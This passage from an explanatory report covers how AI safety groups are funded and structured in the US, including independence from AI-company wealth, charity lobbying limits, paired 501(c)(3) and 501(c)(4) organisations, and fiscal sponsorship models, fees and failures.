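Whether Redwood has this problem depends on who legally paid the grant. Grantmakers such as Coefficient often recommend grants that another body pays, as Open Philanthropy did for Apollo Research, so the name in a grant announcement may not be the payer's. The cap applies if the payer is a private foundation, but the whole grant ordinarily counts if the payer is a charity that runs donor-advised funds.

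Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor in September 2026 that he expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he said was four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings.

### Does AI wealth threaten independence?

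Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If the groups that examine AI companies depend on money from those companies' shares, a fall in share prices would cut their budgets. Donors who still hold shares would also lose money if a grantee's findings hurt the companies. A grantee that knows this might soften a report without being asked.

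The strongest argument against relying on a few donors is the risk to a charity's budget. A charity with one main funder is vulnerable to anything that happens to that funder. A market crash could also hit several AI safety funders at once, so adding more donors would not help much if they all held the same shares.

The case that the money distorts findings is weaker. Stan shows where Redwood's funding comes from, but not that it affected the investigation. Redwood also already has its $36 million grant, while the listings affect future giving. A grantee could fairly reply that a large foundation grant makes it more independent of AI companies because it doesn't need their testing fees. A donor can't take back a completed gift over an unwelcome report, but can decline to give again.

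A grantee's protection therefore depends largely on the terms of the grant. A three-year grant paid in advance, with no right for the funder to approve publications, leaves a group much freer than one that comes up for renewal every year. Reserves also protect a grantee. If the institute spends $2 million a year and its main foundation provides $1.4 million of that, a reserve of $1.4 million would give it a year to replace the foundation.

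The problem is more serious when gifts come directly from AI companies. Varela's *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* describes Claude Corps, a $150 million Anthropic programme that offers nonprofits trained fellows, grants and AI tools. The programme is for nonprofits in general, but an AI safety group that accepted similar help could come to rely on a company it was supposed to scrutinise. Schedule A would show little of this because the public support calculation leaves out donated services and the free use of equipment, so a group could receive half its staff time from an AI company and still report 100% public support.

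## How much lobbying may a charity do, and why do some groups add a 501(c)(4)?

A public charity may spend a limited amount on lobbying, but it may not support or oppose candidates at all. The lobbying limit is high enough for most research groups. Groups that want to campaign for AI laws often need to lobby more than a charity may, so some set up a second organisation under section 501(c)(4).

### What counts as lobbying

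Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, which the IRS says includes bills and resolutions in Congress, state legislatures and local councils. The regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) gives detailed definitions for charities that have opted for a dollar limit on their lobbying.

A charity lobbies directly when it gives its view of specific legislation to a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who helps write laws. For example, the four researchers' institute would be lobbying directly if it emailed a state senator to support a bill that requires outside tests of AI models. Testifying for the bill on its own initiative would also count.

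A message to the public counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act. Encouragement includes asking readers to call their senator, printing the senator's phone number or naming the committee members who are undecided. The institute can praise a bill by name in its newsletter and call for its passage without doing any grassroots lobbying, as long as it avoids all such encouragement. Paid advertising is riskier because the IRS can presume that a mass-media advert is lobbying if it runs in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill, even if it doesn't ask anyone to do anything.

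Legislation includes a law that a charity wants but nobody has introduced, so urging Texans to ask their legislators to copy a California law would be grassroots lobbying. It also includes ballot measures. Voters act as the legislature on these, so a leaflet asking people to vote for an AI measure is direct lobbying. Treaties that need the Senate's approval count from the time the president's representative starts negotiating, so a charity that pressed senators to back an AI treaty during the talks would be lobbying.

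The actions of courts and government agencies are not legislation, which leaves a research group free to do a lot of policy work.

| What the institute does | How the rules treat it |
|---|---|
| Publishes a study of how often AI models deceive their users | Not lobbying |
| Briefs legislators on AI-assisted cyberattacks without discussing any proposal | Not lobbying |
| Publishes a balanced study that concludes a bill should pass | Not lobbying |
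| Ends the same study with "write to your senator" | Grassroots lobbying |
| Comments on an agency's draft rules for reporting AI incidents | Not lobbying |
| Answers a legislative committee's written request for technical advice | Not lobbying |
| Emails a legislator's aide in support of a bill | Direct lobbying |
| Tells its readers which candidate has the better AI policy | Forbidden campaign intervention |

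The balanced study falls under an exception for "nonpartisan analysis, study, or research". As with other educational work, the institute may take a side if it presents the facts fairly, but it must also make the study available to people on both sides of the issue. A fact sheet that left out the contrary evidence would not qualify.

A study can also become lobbying later. Suppose the institute writes a study of a bill and then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to contact their senators. Any writing costs the institute paid in the previous six months may then count as grassroots lobbying. The institute can avoid this by first distributing the study without the letter, for example to universities and newspapers, as widely as similar groups normally distribute theirs.

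### Why a charity can't endorse a candidate

The ban on campaign intervention applies to even small amounts. A charity that gives money to a campaign or publicly backs a candidate can lose its exemption and owe special taxes. It may still hold public forums, run voter registration drives and publish candidates' answers to a questionnaire, provided it favours no candidate. The Congressional Research Service describes an acceptable questionnaire as one that covers a variety of subjects. If the institute asked candidates only about AI and graded their answers, it would find it much harder to defend the result as neutral.

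### How much a charity may spend

Unless a charity chooses otherwise, the IRS applies the "substantial part" test, under which lobbying may not be a substantial part of the charity's activities. The statute doesn't define "substantial". The IRS looks at the money spent and the time that paid staff and volunteers give. Courts have also considered how important lobbying is to the charity's purpose and whether it lobbies continuously. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that people generally read the court precedents as allowing up to about 5%, but this is only a rule of thumb. A charity can lose its exemption for lobbying too much in a single year.

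The alternative is the 501(h) election, which replaces this judgement with a dollar limit. The charity files the one-page Form 5768 at any time during the first tax year it wants the limit to cover, and the election lasts until the charity revokes it. Churches and private foundations can't make the election. According to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, capped at $1 million in total. At most a quarter of the limit can go on grassroots lobbying, as Political Law Briefing (2026) explains.

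For a charity that spends $8 million a year, the four bands come to $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $325,000. It may therefore spend up to $550,000 on lobbying, including at most $137,500 on grassroots lobbying.

| Yearly spending on exempt purposes | Lobbying limit | Limit as a share of spending | Most that can be grassroots |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $2 million | $250,000 | 12.5% | $62,500 |
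| $8 million | $550,000 | 6.9% | $137,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $40 million | $1 million | 2.5% | $250,000 |

If the $8 million charity spent $600,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25% tax on the $50,000 over its limit, or $12,500. A charity can also exceed the grassroots limit alone. Section 4911 of the tax code, which CounselStack reproduces, taxes whichever excess is larger. According to the IRS, a charity loses its exemption only if its average spending over four years is more than 150% of either limit. For this charity, those thresholds are $825,000 a year in total or $206,250 on grassroots lobbying.

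Most charities don't make the election, although many small ones would gain from it. Volunteers' time doesn't count under the dollar limit, and one year over the limit leads to a tax bill instead of putting the exemption at risk. The $1 million cap makes the election less attractive to very large charities, because above $20 million of spending it is less than the 5% commonly assumed to be safe under the older test.

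### What a second organisation makes possible

A 501(c)(4) organisation can spend its whole budget on lobbying, provided the lobbying relates to its social welfare purpose. It can also take part in election campaigns as long as this is not its primary activity. If it campaigns, it may owe 21% tax on the smaller of its campaign spending and its net investment income. A political committee, by contrast, exists mainly to influence elections, and one that registers with the Federal Election Commission generally has to name its larger donors.

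Groups that add a 501(c)(4) keep the charity because giving it up would make it harder to raise money. Donors to a 501(c)(4) generally get no tax deduction, and the organization must usually tell them so when it asks for money. A $100,000 gift to the charity can cost a rich donor as little as $65,000 after tax, while the same gift to the 501(c)(4) costs the full $100,000. Private foundations will also usually prefer to fund the charity, because they are taxed on what they spend on lobbying. A 501(c)(4) that lobbies is barred from federal grants, which matters to a group that wants government research money.

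The two organisations may share staff and managers, but each has to pay its own costs. If a researcher employed by the charity on $150,000 a year works one day a week for the 501(c)(4), the 501(c)(4) should pay the charity $30,000 a year plus a share of the rent and benefits, and the researcher should record the hours. Any lobbying the charity pays for counts toward its own limit, and paying for campaign work breaks the ban.

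Research that both organisations use needs similar care. When the IRS decides whether a charity wrote a report mainly for lobbying, it considers who used the report to lobby, and the regulation in eCFR treats related and unrelated organisations differently. The charity is safest if it publishes the report widely before its sister organisation campaigns with it.

### The Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund

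The Center for AI Safety is a research charity in San Francisco. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is its 501(c)(4) counterpart and describes itself as a nonpartisan advocacy organisation. It formed in July 2023 and raised $718,870 by the end of that year, according to Intellispect, which publishes extracts from tax returns.

In 2024, the Action Fund raised $3,577,153 and spent $2,394,762, according to the return reproduced by Siviq, another site that compiles nonprofit filings. It paid $501,237 to outside lobbyists and reported no campaign activity. It also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, which the governor vetoed that September.

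A charity of the same size could not have done this safely. Its lobbying limit would have been about $270,000, and the fees for outside lobbyists alone were about 186% of that. A charity that lobbied at that rate for four years would have lost its exemption. For the limit to cover those fees, a charity would have needed to spend about $7 million a year, and even then it could not have lobbied through its own staff without exceeding the limit.

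Dan Hendrycks, who runs the charity, is also the Action Fund's unpaid president and worked five hours a week for it in 2024. The Action Fund had four employees and two voting board members, one of them independent. The fund answered "no" to the form's question about whether it was related to any other organisation. "Related" generally means linked by control, so sharing a president does not by itself make that answer wrong. But the answer is hard to reconcile with the fund's report that a consolidated audit covered its accounts, because such an audit normally combines organisations under common control.

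The fund also received $98,798 in donated services and facilities from a donor the return doesn't identify. If the charity provided them, any part that was used for lobbying would count toward the charity's limit. Neither point is evidence of wrongdoing, but a reader could reasonably ask the Action Fund about both.

### Anthropic's gift to Public First Action

The AI developer Anthropic (2026) gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organisation that promotes AI safeguards, and announced another $20 million in July. The $40 million total is about eleven times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund raised in 2024. Under the 501(h) election, a charity could have spent at most $1 million a year of that money on lobbying.

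Anthropic gave the money for public education and policy work and barred its use to influence the election of any candidate. This restriction controls how Anthropic's own money is spent, but it has less effect on Public First Action as a whole. If Anthropic covers the policy work, the organisation can use more of its other donors' money for elections. A bigger policy budget also lets it spend more on campaigns before campaigning becomes its primary activity.

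Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI rules, although the policies it advocates would also bind it. Anthropic announced both gifts, so legislators and reporters can take that interest into account.

### Where an outsider can see the lobbying

Charities report their lobbying on the IRS's *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2024). Part I covers campaign activity, so an entry there by a 501(c)(3) organisation is a warning sign. Charities that made the 501(h) election fill in Part II-A, which shows their lobbying spending and its limits. Other charities that lobby fill in Part II-B.

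The 501(c)(4) files a separate return under its own employer identification number, so a search for the charity alone can miss it. That return may show less about lobbying than the charity's Schedule C does. The Action Fund's $501,237, for example, covers only outside lobbyists, while the pay of employees who lobbied is included in the general salary figure. Returns also arrive late. The Action Fund signed its 2024 return on November 17, 2025, more than a year after the veto of SB 1047.

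Lobbying registers show spending sooner than tax returns do. Organisations whose paid lobbyists exceed certain thresholds must register under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act and file regular reports. The Action Fund registered in September 2023. The reported amounts are estimates rounded to the nearest $10,000. The form offers three accounting methods, two of which use definitions from the tax code, as shown in a January 2026 filing by another advocacy group (The Alliance for Secure AI Action, 2026). A group's register entries may therefore differ from its tax return even when both are correct. The federal register also leaves out state lobbying, so anyone looking for lobbying on California's SB 1047 would need that state's register.

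### Do these pairs hide donors?

Critics of these pairs reasonably object that donors can stay anonymous. The Action Fund raised about $3.5 million in gifts in 2024, and the public copy of its return withholds every donor's name. Legislators lobbied by a group that shares a respected research charity's name can't tell from the filing whether a rival AI company, a worried individual or an investor paid for the meeting.

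A public charity can also withhold its donors' names, so moving lobbying into a 501(c)(4) hides nothing that the charity's return would have revealed. Pairing the two does allow much more lobbying with anonymous money. The objection to this anonymity is strongest when a 501(c)(4) spends money on elections, because a political committee would usually have to name its donors.

Groups that want to lobby and do charitable work commonly set up both a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(4), according to the Congressional Research Service. In *Regan v. Taxation with Representation of Washington* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limits on charities' lobbying because Congress may decline to subsidise it through tax exemption and deductible gifts. Lobbying through a 501(c)(4) is consistent with that choice because donors pay for it without a deduction. In 2021, the court also gave donors' privacy some protection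 by striking down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state. In August 2026, a federal appeals court was still considering a challenge to the donor reporting that the IRS requires of charities.

Some donors are publicly known anyway because funders publish lists of their grants. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* records that in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant programme, recommended $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety and $772,000 for its Action Fund. The larger sum is more than a fifth of what the Action Fund raised in 2024.

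## How does fiscal sponsorship work?

Many AI safety teams are too small or temporary to justify setting up a charity, let alone both a charity and a 501(c)(4) organisation. They can instead work through a fiscal sponsor, which receives and controls the money for their work and usually charges a percentage of it.

The tax code and its regulations do not define fiscal sponsorship, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721, the "Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026"* (2026). The bill would add a definition but is not in force. Lawyers at Adler & Colvin write in *What is fiscal sponsorship* (2012) that people use the term for many different arrangements, sometimes wrongly. Two sponsors can therefore offer a team very different terms under the same name.

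### Why the sponsor must control the money

A sponsored project usually has no tax exemption of its own, so donors could not deduct gifts made directly to it. They can deduct a gift to the sponsor only if the sponsor is the real recipient. The IRS looks at whether the sponsor has "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use". If the sponsor lacks that control and discretion, it is a conduit, and the IRS may treat the gift as made directly to whoever ends up with the money.

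This wording comes from *Rev. Rul. 62-113* (1962), in which the IRS considered a church fund for missionaries. A parent gave to the fund while their son was one of the missionaries, and the fund reimbursed some of his expenses. The parent could deduct the gifts because the church decided how to spend the fund. The parent could not have deducted a gift marked for the son alone, or one that the church had agreed to spend on him.

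Suppose a donor gives a sponsor $10,000 for its project on deceptive AI, led by a researcher named Maya. The donor can deduct the gift because, if Maya quits, the sponsor can appoint someone else or spend the money on similar research. If the donor instead requires the sponsor to pay the $10,000 to Maya whatever happens, the gift is to Maya, and the donor can't deduct it even though the cheque named a charity.

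In *Rev. Rul. 63-252* (1963), the IRS applied the same reasoning to US charities that send money abroad. It refused deductions for gifts to a charity whose charter required it to forward its money to a foreign organisation, and for gifts to a charity that had agreed to raise money for a foreign organisation, where donors gave for that purpose. But donors could deduct gifts to a charity that reviewed and approved the purpose of each foreign grant and paid it from general funds. American donors therefore can't deduct gifts to a British AI safety group by giving through a US charity set up simply to forward the money.

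The IRS went further in *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966) and allowed a US charity to raise money for a foreign organisation's research project. The charity's board approved each project before asking donors to support it, and required the researchers to account for their spending. The board could withdraw its approval at any time and use the money for another charitable purpose. The charity refused gifts that had to go to the foreign organisation whatever the charity decided.

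A sponsor also has to protect its own tax exemption. Under *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), a charity may fund groups that are not exempt if it limits the money to specific projects that further its own purposes, keeps control and discretion over its use, and keeps records showing the money served those purposes. On record-keeping, Manifold's *Legal notes international payments fiscal sponsorship*, working notes from the charity behind Manifund, concluded that staff should perhaps have to explain in writing why each project qualifies, and that foreign grantees needed to track their spending.

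A charity that ignores these rules can lose its tax exemption as well as its donors' deductions. In *Determination Letter 201520013* (2015), the IRS revoked the exemption of a charity that had acted as a conduit for a foreign organisation.

Sponsors often promise projects a lot of freedom. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also sponsors projects, says that founders "maintain autonomy and decision-making authority" while it provides oversight. A sponsor can offer this freedom and still keep control as long as it delegates only the daily decisions and can stop a payment or close a project.

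Chiodini and Colvin (2011), in *The Use of LLCs in Fiscal Sponsorship*, insist that sponsors can actually use these powers. A sponsor may refuse to pay a grantee it no longer thinks can run the project, or close an internal project and use the money for another programme that better serves the donors' charitable purposes. The donors' terms, state charity law and the sponsor's agreement with the project still limit how it can spend the money. Chiodini and Colvin admit that project leaders can find the sponsor's control hard to accept, since they often knew the funders before the sponsor did.

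### Three ways to sponsor a project

Lawyers label the types of sponsorship with letters. *The Models*, a summary of Gregory Colvin and Stephanie Petit's handbook, covers six of them. The most common are Model A, in which the project becomes part of the sponsor, and Model C, in which the sponsor makes grants to a separate group. Model L, in which the sponsor owns a company that runs the project, is useful in fewer cases.

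| | Model A: part of the sponsor | Model C: grants to a separate group | Model L: company owned by the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff? | Sponsor | Project | Company |
| Who owns the research output? | Sponsor, unless the agreement says otherwise | Usually the project | Company |
| Who signs contracts? | Sponsor | Project | Company |
| Who is liable for the project's actions? | Sponsor | Mainly the project | Company, with rare exceptions |
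| Who files the returns? | Sponsor | Sponsor reports its grants, and the project files whatever its own status requires | Sponsor includes the company in its Form 990, and the company handles payroll taxes |

In Model A fiscal sponsorship, the team applies to the sponsor and signs an agreement. The sponsor then adopts the work as its own programme, hires the researchers and sets aside the money it receives for the project. If the researchers want to rent an office or buy computing time, the sponsor signs the contract and pays the bill.

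Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscally sponsored entities … Model A* points out that the project has no separate legal existence, so its lobbying counts toward the sponsor's limit, together with that of the sponsor's other Model A projects. The project also might not own its papers and code. Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) gives the terms of one Model A sponsor outside AI safety, which owns a project's intellectual property unless a written agreement says otherwise. If the sponsor gets into financial trouble, the project's money may be at risk.

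A team with no legal existence also needs someone who can enforce its agreement with the sponsor. Chiodini and Colvin recommend that the project's director or an advisory committee sign the agreement so that they have standing to do so.

In **Model C**, the project is a separate person or organisation that runs its own payroll, buys its own insurance and may owe tax on the grants. It applies to the sponsor, which checks whether the work is charitable, approves it and signs a grant agreement. The sponsor then raises money, passes it on in one or more grants and collects reports on the spending. Some sponsors pay only after the project has spent its own money, which would be difficult for a team with salaries to pay and no savings.

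A Model C project can most easily go wrong in its fundraising. Nonprofit Law Blog's *A deeper examination model C fiscal sponsorship* advises that people connected with the project should raise money as authorised agents of the sponsor, for the project's charitable purposes. If the project raises money for itself, the sponsor becomes a conduit and donors lose their deductions. Model C sponsors don't usually give general support, because the project isn't otherwise bound to spend its money on charitable work.

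Careless wording can make a sponsor look like a conduit even when the agreement is sound. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* describes its Model C service as receiving donations "earmarked for a group/project", which is close to the language the IRS uses for gifts that aren't tax-deductible. Deductibility depends on whether Educopia can decline to pass the money on. Erin Bradrick, a nonprofit lawyer, wants to reduce this confusion by using "fiscal sponsorship" only for Model A. Her colleague at Nonprofit Law Blog agrees, but defends Model C as a lawful arrangement that deserves another name.

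In **Model L**, the sponsor forms a limited liability company (LLC) and is its only owner. For federal income tax, the IRS normally treats the LLC's activities as the sponsor's own, so the LLC doesn't need a separate exemption. But under state law, the LLC is responsible for its own debts.

Chiodini and Colvin give the example of a community foundation that wants to sponsor camping trips for children. If a child were badly hurt on a trip run under Model A, the family could sue the foundation and reach much of its wealth. An AI safety sponsor might have similar worries about a project that tests whether AI agents can break into computer systems. If the sponsor put the project in an LLC, a claim would normally reach only the LLC's assets.

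The company can also receive money in its own name. Private foundations can generally make grants to it without exercising expenditure responsibility if its owner is a public charity they don't control. Donors can deduct gifts to it under a 2012 IRS notice, cited in Business Law Today's *Nonprofit LLCs* (2017).

But the protection from lawsuits depends on the sponsor treating the company as separate. Nixon Peabody's *Utilizing disregarded entity status for nonprofits forming new entities* (2025) recommends separate bank accounts and financial statements, and formal approval whenever the charity puts money into the company. If the sponsor mixes its money with the company's or runs the company day to day, a court may make the sponsor pay the company's debts. State tax exemptions also may not cover the company. When Chiodini and Colvin wrote their article, California charged even a charity's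 LLC at least $800 a year.

Model L also leaves the project's leaders in a weak position in a dispute, because the sponsor appoints the company's managers and can dismiss them at will. The sponsor therefore controls both parties to any agreement it makes with the company. The leaders can ask for their own rights under the agreement, including a right to end the sponsorship and move the project elsewhere. For a three-person team that only writes papers, the extra protection is unlikely to be worth the paperwork.

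### Sponsorship or operations support?

A charity that already has its own exemption may still want help with payroll, bookkeeping and hiring. Colvin and Petit classify this help as a type of fiscal sponsorship, Model F, even though the helper never receives the charity's donations as its own money. Impact Ops, for example, sells finance, recruitment and other services to nonprofits but does not sponsor projects.

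A team can tell a fiscal sponsor from a bookkeeping service by checking whose name goes on the grant agreement. If a funder will pay only a public charity and the team isn't one, hiring a bookkeeper won't make it eligible. The charity Anti Entropy runs a sponsorship programme called SparkWell and receives the grants for SparkWell's projects. SparkWell has used Impact Ops for its own bookkeeping.

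### Sponsors that take AI safety projects

AI safety teams can choose between several fiscal sponsors. In May 2026, the AISafety.com directory *Founder Toolkit* listed Ashgro, SparkWell and Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* page invites new applicants, and Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* offers places to programmes that will start within six months. Manifund still hosts proposals from charitable projects in 2026, and its *Ways to give* page explains its fees.

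| Sponsor | Arrangement | Fee | Who can apply | Projects, past or present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Model A | Typically 5–10% of project revenue | AI safety projects too small or temporary to set up a charity | Timaeus, AISafety.info |
| Convergence Analysis | Holds grants and pays the team | About 7% of project spending | AI safety, AI governance or existential risk work that spends at least $100,000 a year | Modeling Cooperation, Technologies for Pandemic Defense |
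| SparkWell | Temporary home for 6, 12 or 24 months | 7% of money raised, at launch | Early projects that plan to become independent | AI Safety Brazil, Open Memetics Institute |
| Rethink Priorities | Holds grants and employs staff | Typically from 14% | Projects that fit its mission and have or expect funding | Apollo Research, Epoch |
| Manifund | Grants to outside projects, closest to Model C | Up to 5% | Charitable projects that post a public proposal | Apollo Research (grant) |

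The directory also lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which mainly helps university research groups. (An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) Another sponsor it lists is Players Philanthropy Fund, a general sponsor with more than 600 projects.

Most of these fees are low for sponsors that provide full administrative support. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* gives the usual range as 10–15% for Model A and 4–9% for Model C. Among general sponsors, Educopia charges new Model A projects 15%. Tides charges 9%, or 15% on government money because government grants need more auditing. SparkWell got a grant to build its programme, so its fees did not have to cover all its costs.

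Fee percentages alone are a poor guide to value because sponsors' services differ so much. Rethink Priorities runs hiring rounds, organises events and helps staff get British or American work visas. Manifund mainly finds money for projects and pays it out, so a team it funds still has to arrange its own payroll. Ashgro and Convergence fall in between, handling payments and accounts but leaving the team to find its own funding.

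A team also can't assume a sponsor will accept it. By the end of 2025, Rethink Priorities had received 195 expressions of interest in sponsorship and supported 15 projects. Some of the other 180 may have gone elsewhere or never raised any money, but a new team should probably approach several sponsors at once. The 15 projects had spent $19.7 million, an average of about $1.3 million each, so Rethink Priorities' service may also be more than a small team needs. Convergence promises an answer within two weeks of a first call and says it often turns projects down only because it lacks capacity.

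### Is a 7% fee worth paying?

Suppose a foundation that funds only public charities promises three researchers a $300,000 grant for a year's work. A fiscal sponsor that charges 7% of revenue would keep $21,000, leaving $279,000, or $93,000 per person, for salary, benefits, equipment and all other expenses.

The fee depends on what the percentage applies to. On a $300,000 grant, a sponsor that charges 7% of spending, roughly Convergence's rate, would take about $19,600, because the grant has to cover both the spending and the fee. A sponsor that charges 14% of the whole grant would take $42,000. Teams should also ask about extra charges. Northeastern University School of Law mentions setup fees and credit card costs, and Superbloom bills projects directly for needs beyond its standard services.

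If the researchers formed their own charity, they would pay the $600 fee for a full application and probably wait about six months for the IRS's decision before they could get the foundation's money. By contrast, the leader of one SparkWell project said it was running "in a matter of weeks".

The application fee is a small part of the cost of running an independent charity. The charity would also need a board, a payroll system, insurance, accounts and an annual return. If this work took one researcher a day a week, it would use $18,600 of the grant in staff time. The application fee brings that to $19,200, nearly as much as the sponsor's $21,000, and the charity would still have to pay for insurance and any accountant. Tides puts the administrative and overhead costs of a well-run independent nonprofit at 20–30% of revenue, or $60,000–$90,000 here. But Tides sells sponsorship, and its estimate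 may include costs such as rent that a sponsored project would have to pay anyway.

For a one-year project of this size, sponsorship is probably the better choice, but it becomes less attractive as the budget grows. At $1.3 million a year, a 7% fee is about $91,000, roughly what the team spends on one researcher. The team could hire a full-time operations manager for that money and keep control of its own assets. Some sponsors charge larger projects a lower percentage, so the budget has to be larger before leaving saves money.

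Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship* explains that under Model A, the sponsor charges the fee to its own restricted fund, the money it has set aside for the project. The fee therefore isn't really a payment from one organisation to another. The researchers can negotiate the percentage before they join, but the $300,000 belongs to the sponsor from the day it arrives.

### Leaving a sponsor

How hard it is to leave a sponsor depends mostly on what the project already owns. A Model C project has its own staff, contracts and research, so the sponsor only has to grant it any remaining money or send that money to a new sponsor. A Model L sponsor can transfer its ownership of the company to another charity. The company keeps its staff and contracts, although funders may have the right to approve the change. A Model A project has no staff or property of its own, so its leaders have to arrange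 each transfer with the sponsor.

Apollo Research began as a fiscally sponsored project. Rethink Priorities sponsored it in 2023 and was still supporting it in 2025. In 2026, Apollo announced its move into a public benefit corporation.

The staff were the most urgent part of the move. Rethink Priorities hires project staff through its own American and British entities, or through an outside employer in other countries. Apollo's company therefore had to become the employer of anyone working for Apollo under those arrangements. Work visas are usually tied to an employer, so a researcher whose visa depended on the sponsor could not simply start work for the new company. Any contracts the sponsor had signed for offices, software or computing time would also have had to be put in the new company's name.

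The company also had to buy the intellectual property, and the remaining charitable money stayed behind.

Leaving is easier for a project that becomes a charity. According to Chiodini and Colvin, the sponsor can transfer a Model A project and its funding to a new nonprofit once that nonprofit has its own tax exemption. The charity doesn't have to buy the research because the assets remain in charitable use. Gifts that donors restricted to the project's work still fund that work.

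If a team wants to leave its sponsor on January 1 and the IRS takes 191 days, it must apply for its own tax exemption by late June. One application in five takes longer. Until the IRS decides, the sponsor can keep the staff on its payroll and continue to receive grants.

The best time to settle these questions is before joining. A team can ask the sponsor to agree in writing how much notice either side must give, how soon the sponsor will release the money, and who will get the project's name, website, data and code. Under terms like Superbloom's, a team that doesn't ask about intellectual property could leave with its staff and funding but need the sponsor's permission to use the code it wrote.

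## What can go wrong when a sponsor holds the money?

Suppose Maya's sponsor tells her that her project has $300,000. The sponsor holds that money in its own bank account, often one it uses for many projects, and its records show how much it has set aside for her work. If the sponsor runs out of cash or shuts down, her salary can stop even though she raised enough to cover it.

Fiscal sponsors get into financial difficulty much less often than other groups because they usually have strong financial controls, says Brian Mittendorf, a nonprofit accounting specialist at Ohio State University, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A nonprofit thought it had $170,000 in the bank* (2025). The article is about a sponsor that lacked such controls.

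### A sponsor that spent its projects' money

The Federation of Neighborhood Centers (FNC), a Philadelphia charity, sponsored community projects in fields such as urban farming and the arts. Its yearly revenue grew from $774,000 in 2019 to $4.76 million in 2023, and its bookkeeping didn't keep up. FNC let projects draw cheques for money they didn't have, and it didn't always collect receipts. It also sent projects some balance statements that were out of date or wrong.

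A shared account makes this kind of problem hard to notice. Suppose Maya's sponsor also houses a second project, whose only funding is a $150,000 government grant that pays out after the work is done. The sponsor lets that project spend $150,000 from the shared account in advance. Maya's statement still shows $300,000, but only $150,000 is left in the bank. If the government pays, the money is replaced and she never finds out. But if it refuses because receipts are missing, the sponsor is $150,000 short, and Maya may not learn this until new gifts stop covering the gap.

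Many of FNC's projects had grants of this type, according to WHYY's *We have to save ourselves*. Thaddeus Squire of Social Impact Commons, which helped FNC wind down, told the Inquirer that "money that was borrowed was not put back." He and FNC's new chief executive said they saw no sign of theft.

One of the projects was Lil' Filmmakers, which teaches young people to make films and was supposed to have $170,000. In March 2025, FNC failed to pay the rent on the project's studio and had to cover late fees. On August 27, the director and her four staff were not paid. FNC's chief executive, who had started the day before, had frozen payments while he worked out how much each project should have. In November, FNC announced that it would end its sponsorship programme on December 31.

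A financial review found that 24 active projects had lost $426,081, an average of about $18,000 each. Campaigners for the affected groups put the loss at $719,812 across 62 organisations. The review counted only current clients, which may explain part of the difference. Even the lower figure understates the damage, because projects could not access their money for months. Ones Up, a youth employment programme with a budget of about $800,000, closed permanently.

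Belknap, one of the leaders of a project called PB&J, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he asked FNC for financial records, it sent him an incomplete set and then, ten minutes later, a completely different one. PB&J ended its contract in January 2025, in time to get all its money back, although the money didn't arrive until May.

Other failed sponsors had warning signs too. CharityWatch's *Nonprofit Fiscal Sponsor Ends Services to Grassroots Charities* (2025) reports that Fusion Partnerships in Baltimore had tax liens and a critical audit of its government funding before it ended its services. The International Humanities Center, which collapsed around the start of 2012, had been under a long IRS audit. Nonprofit Quarterly's *A Global Nonprofit Ponzi Scheme* says the center's head reportedly admitted that it owed $1 million or more and had only $10,000.

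### What restrictions and contracts protect

A sponsor that houses a project usually records gifts for it in a restricted fund and pays the project's costs from that fund, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026). If a foundation gives $300,000 for research on deceptive AI, the sponsor cannot legally spend the money on another project's payroll, and the state attorney general can enforce the restriction.

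But a restriction does not put the money in a separate account or stop anyone from spending it. If the sponsor becomes insolvent, a project can argue that the sponsor held restricted gifts in trust for a particular purpose, so the sponsor's creditors can't take them. That argument is much stronger if the project can trace its gifts to money the sponsor still has. A shared account makes tracing harder, and if the money is gone, the only ways to recover anything are to sue people or claim on insurance.

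Lawsuits over the sponsor's other projects create a similar risk, which the sponsor can reduce by putting dangerous work in a separate company. Because Maya's money is restricted, the sponsor has grounds to resist using it to pay another project's damages, but a long dispute could still freeze her budget.

A team can get some protection by asking for an agreement with the sponsor that requires a separate bank account, monthly balances and a ban on lending its money to other projects. These terms are most useful while the sponsor is solvent, because they help the team spot a problem and leave. If the sponsor collapses, the team will have a good legal claim, but the sponsor won't have the money to pay it.

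Before signing, a team should read the sponsor's latest audited accounts and compare its donor-restricted funds with the assets it has to cover them. If a sponsor reports $10 million in restricted funds but has $6 million in cash and investments and $2 million in grants that funders have promised but not yet paid, the team should ask what makes up the other $2 million. There may be a good explanation, such as a building that a donor gave for a project.

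The team can also limit how much money the sponsor holds at once. If the foundation pays Maya's $300,000 in four quarterly instalments, a sudden failure of the sponsor puts much less of it at risk. But frequent instalments give the funder more influence over the research.

### Effective Ventures and Open Collective Foundation

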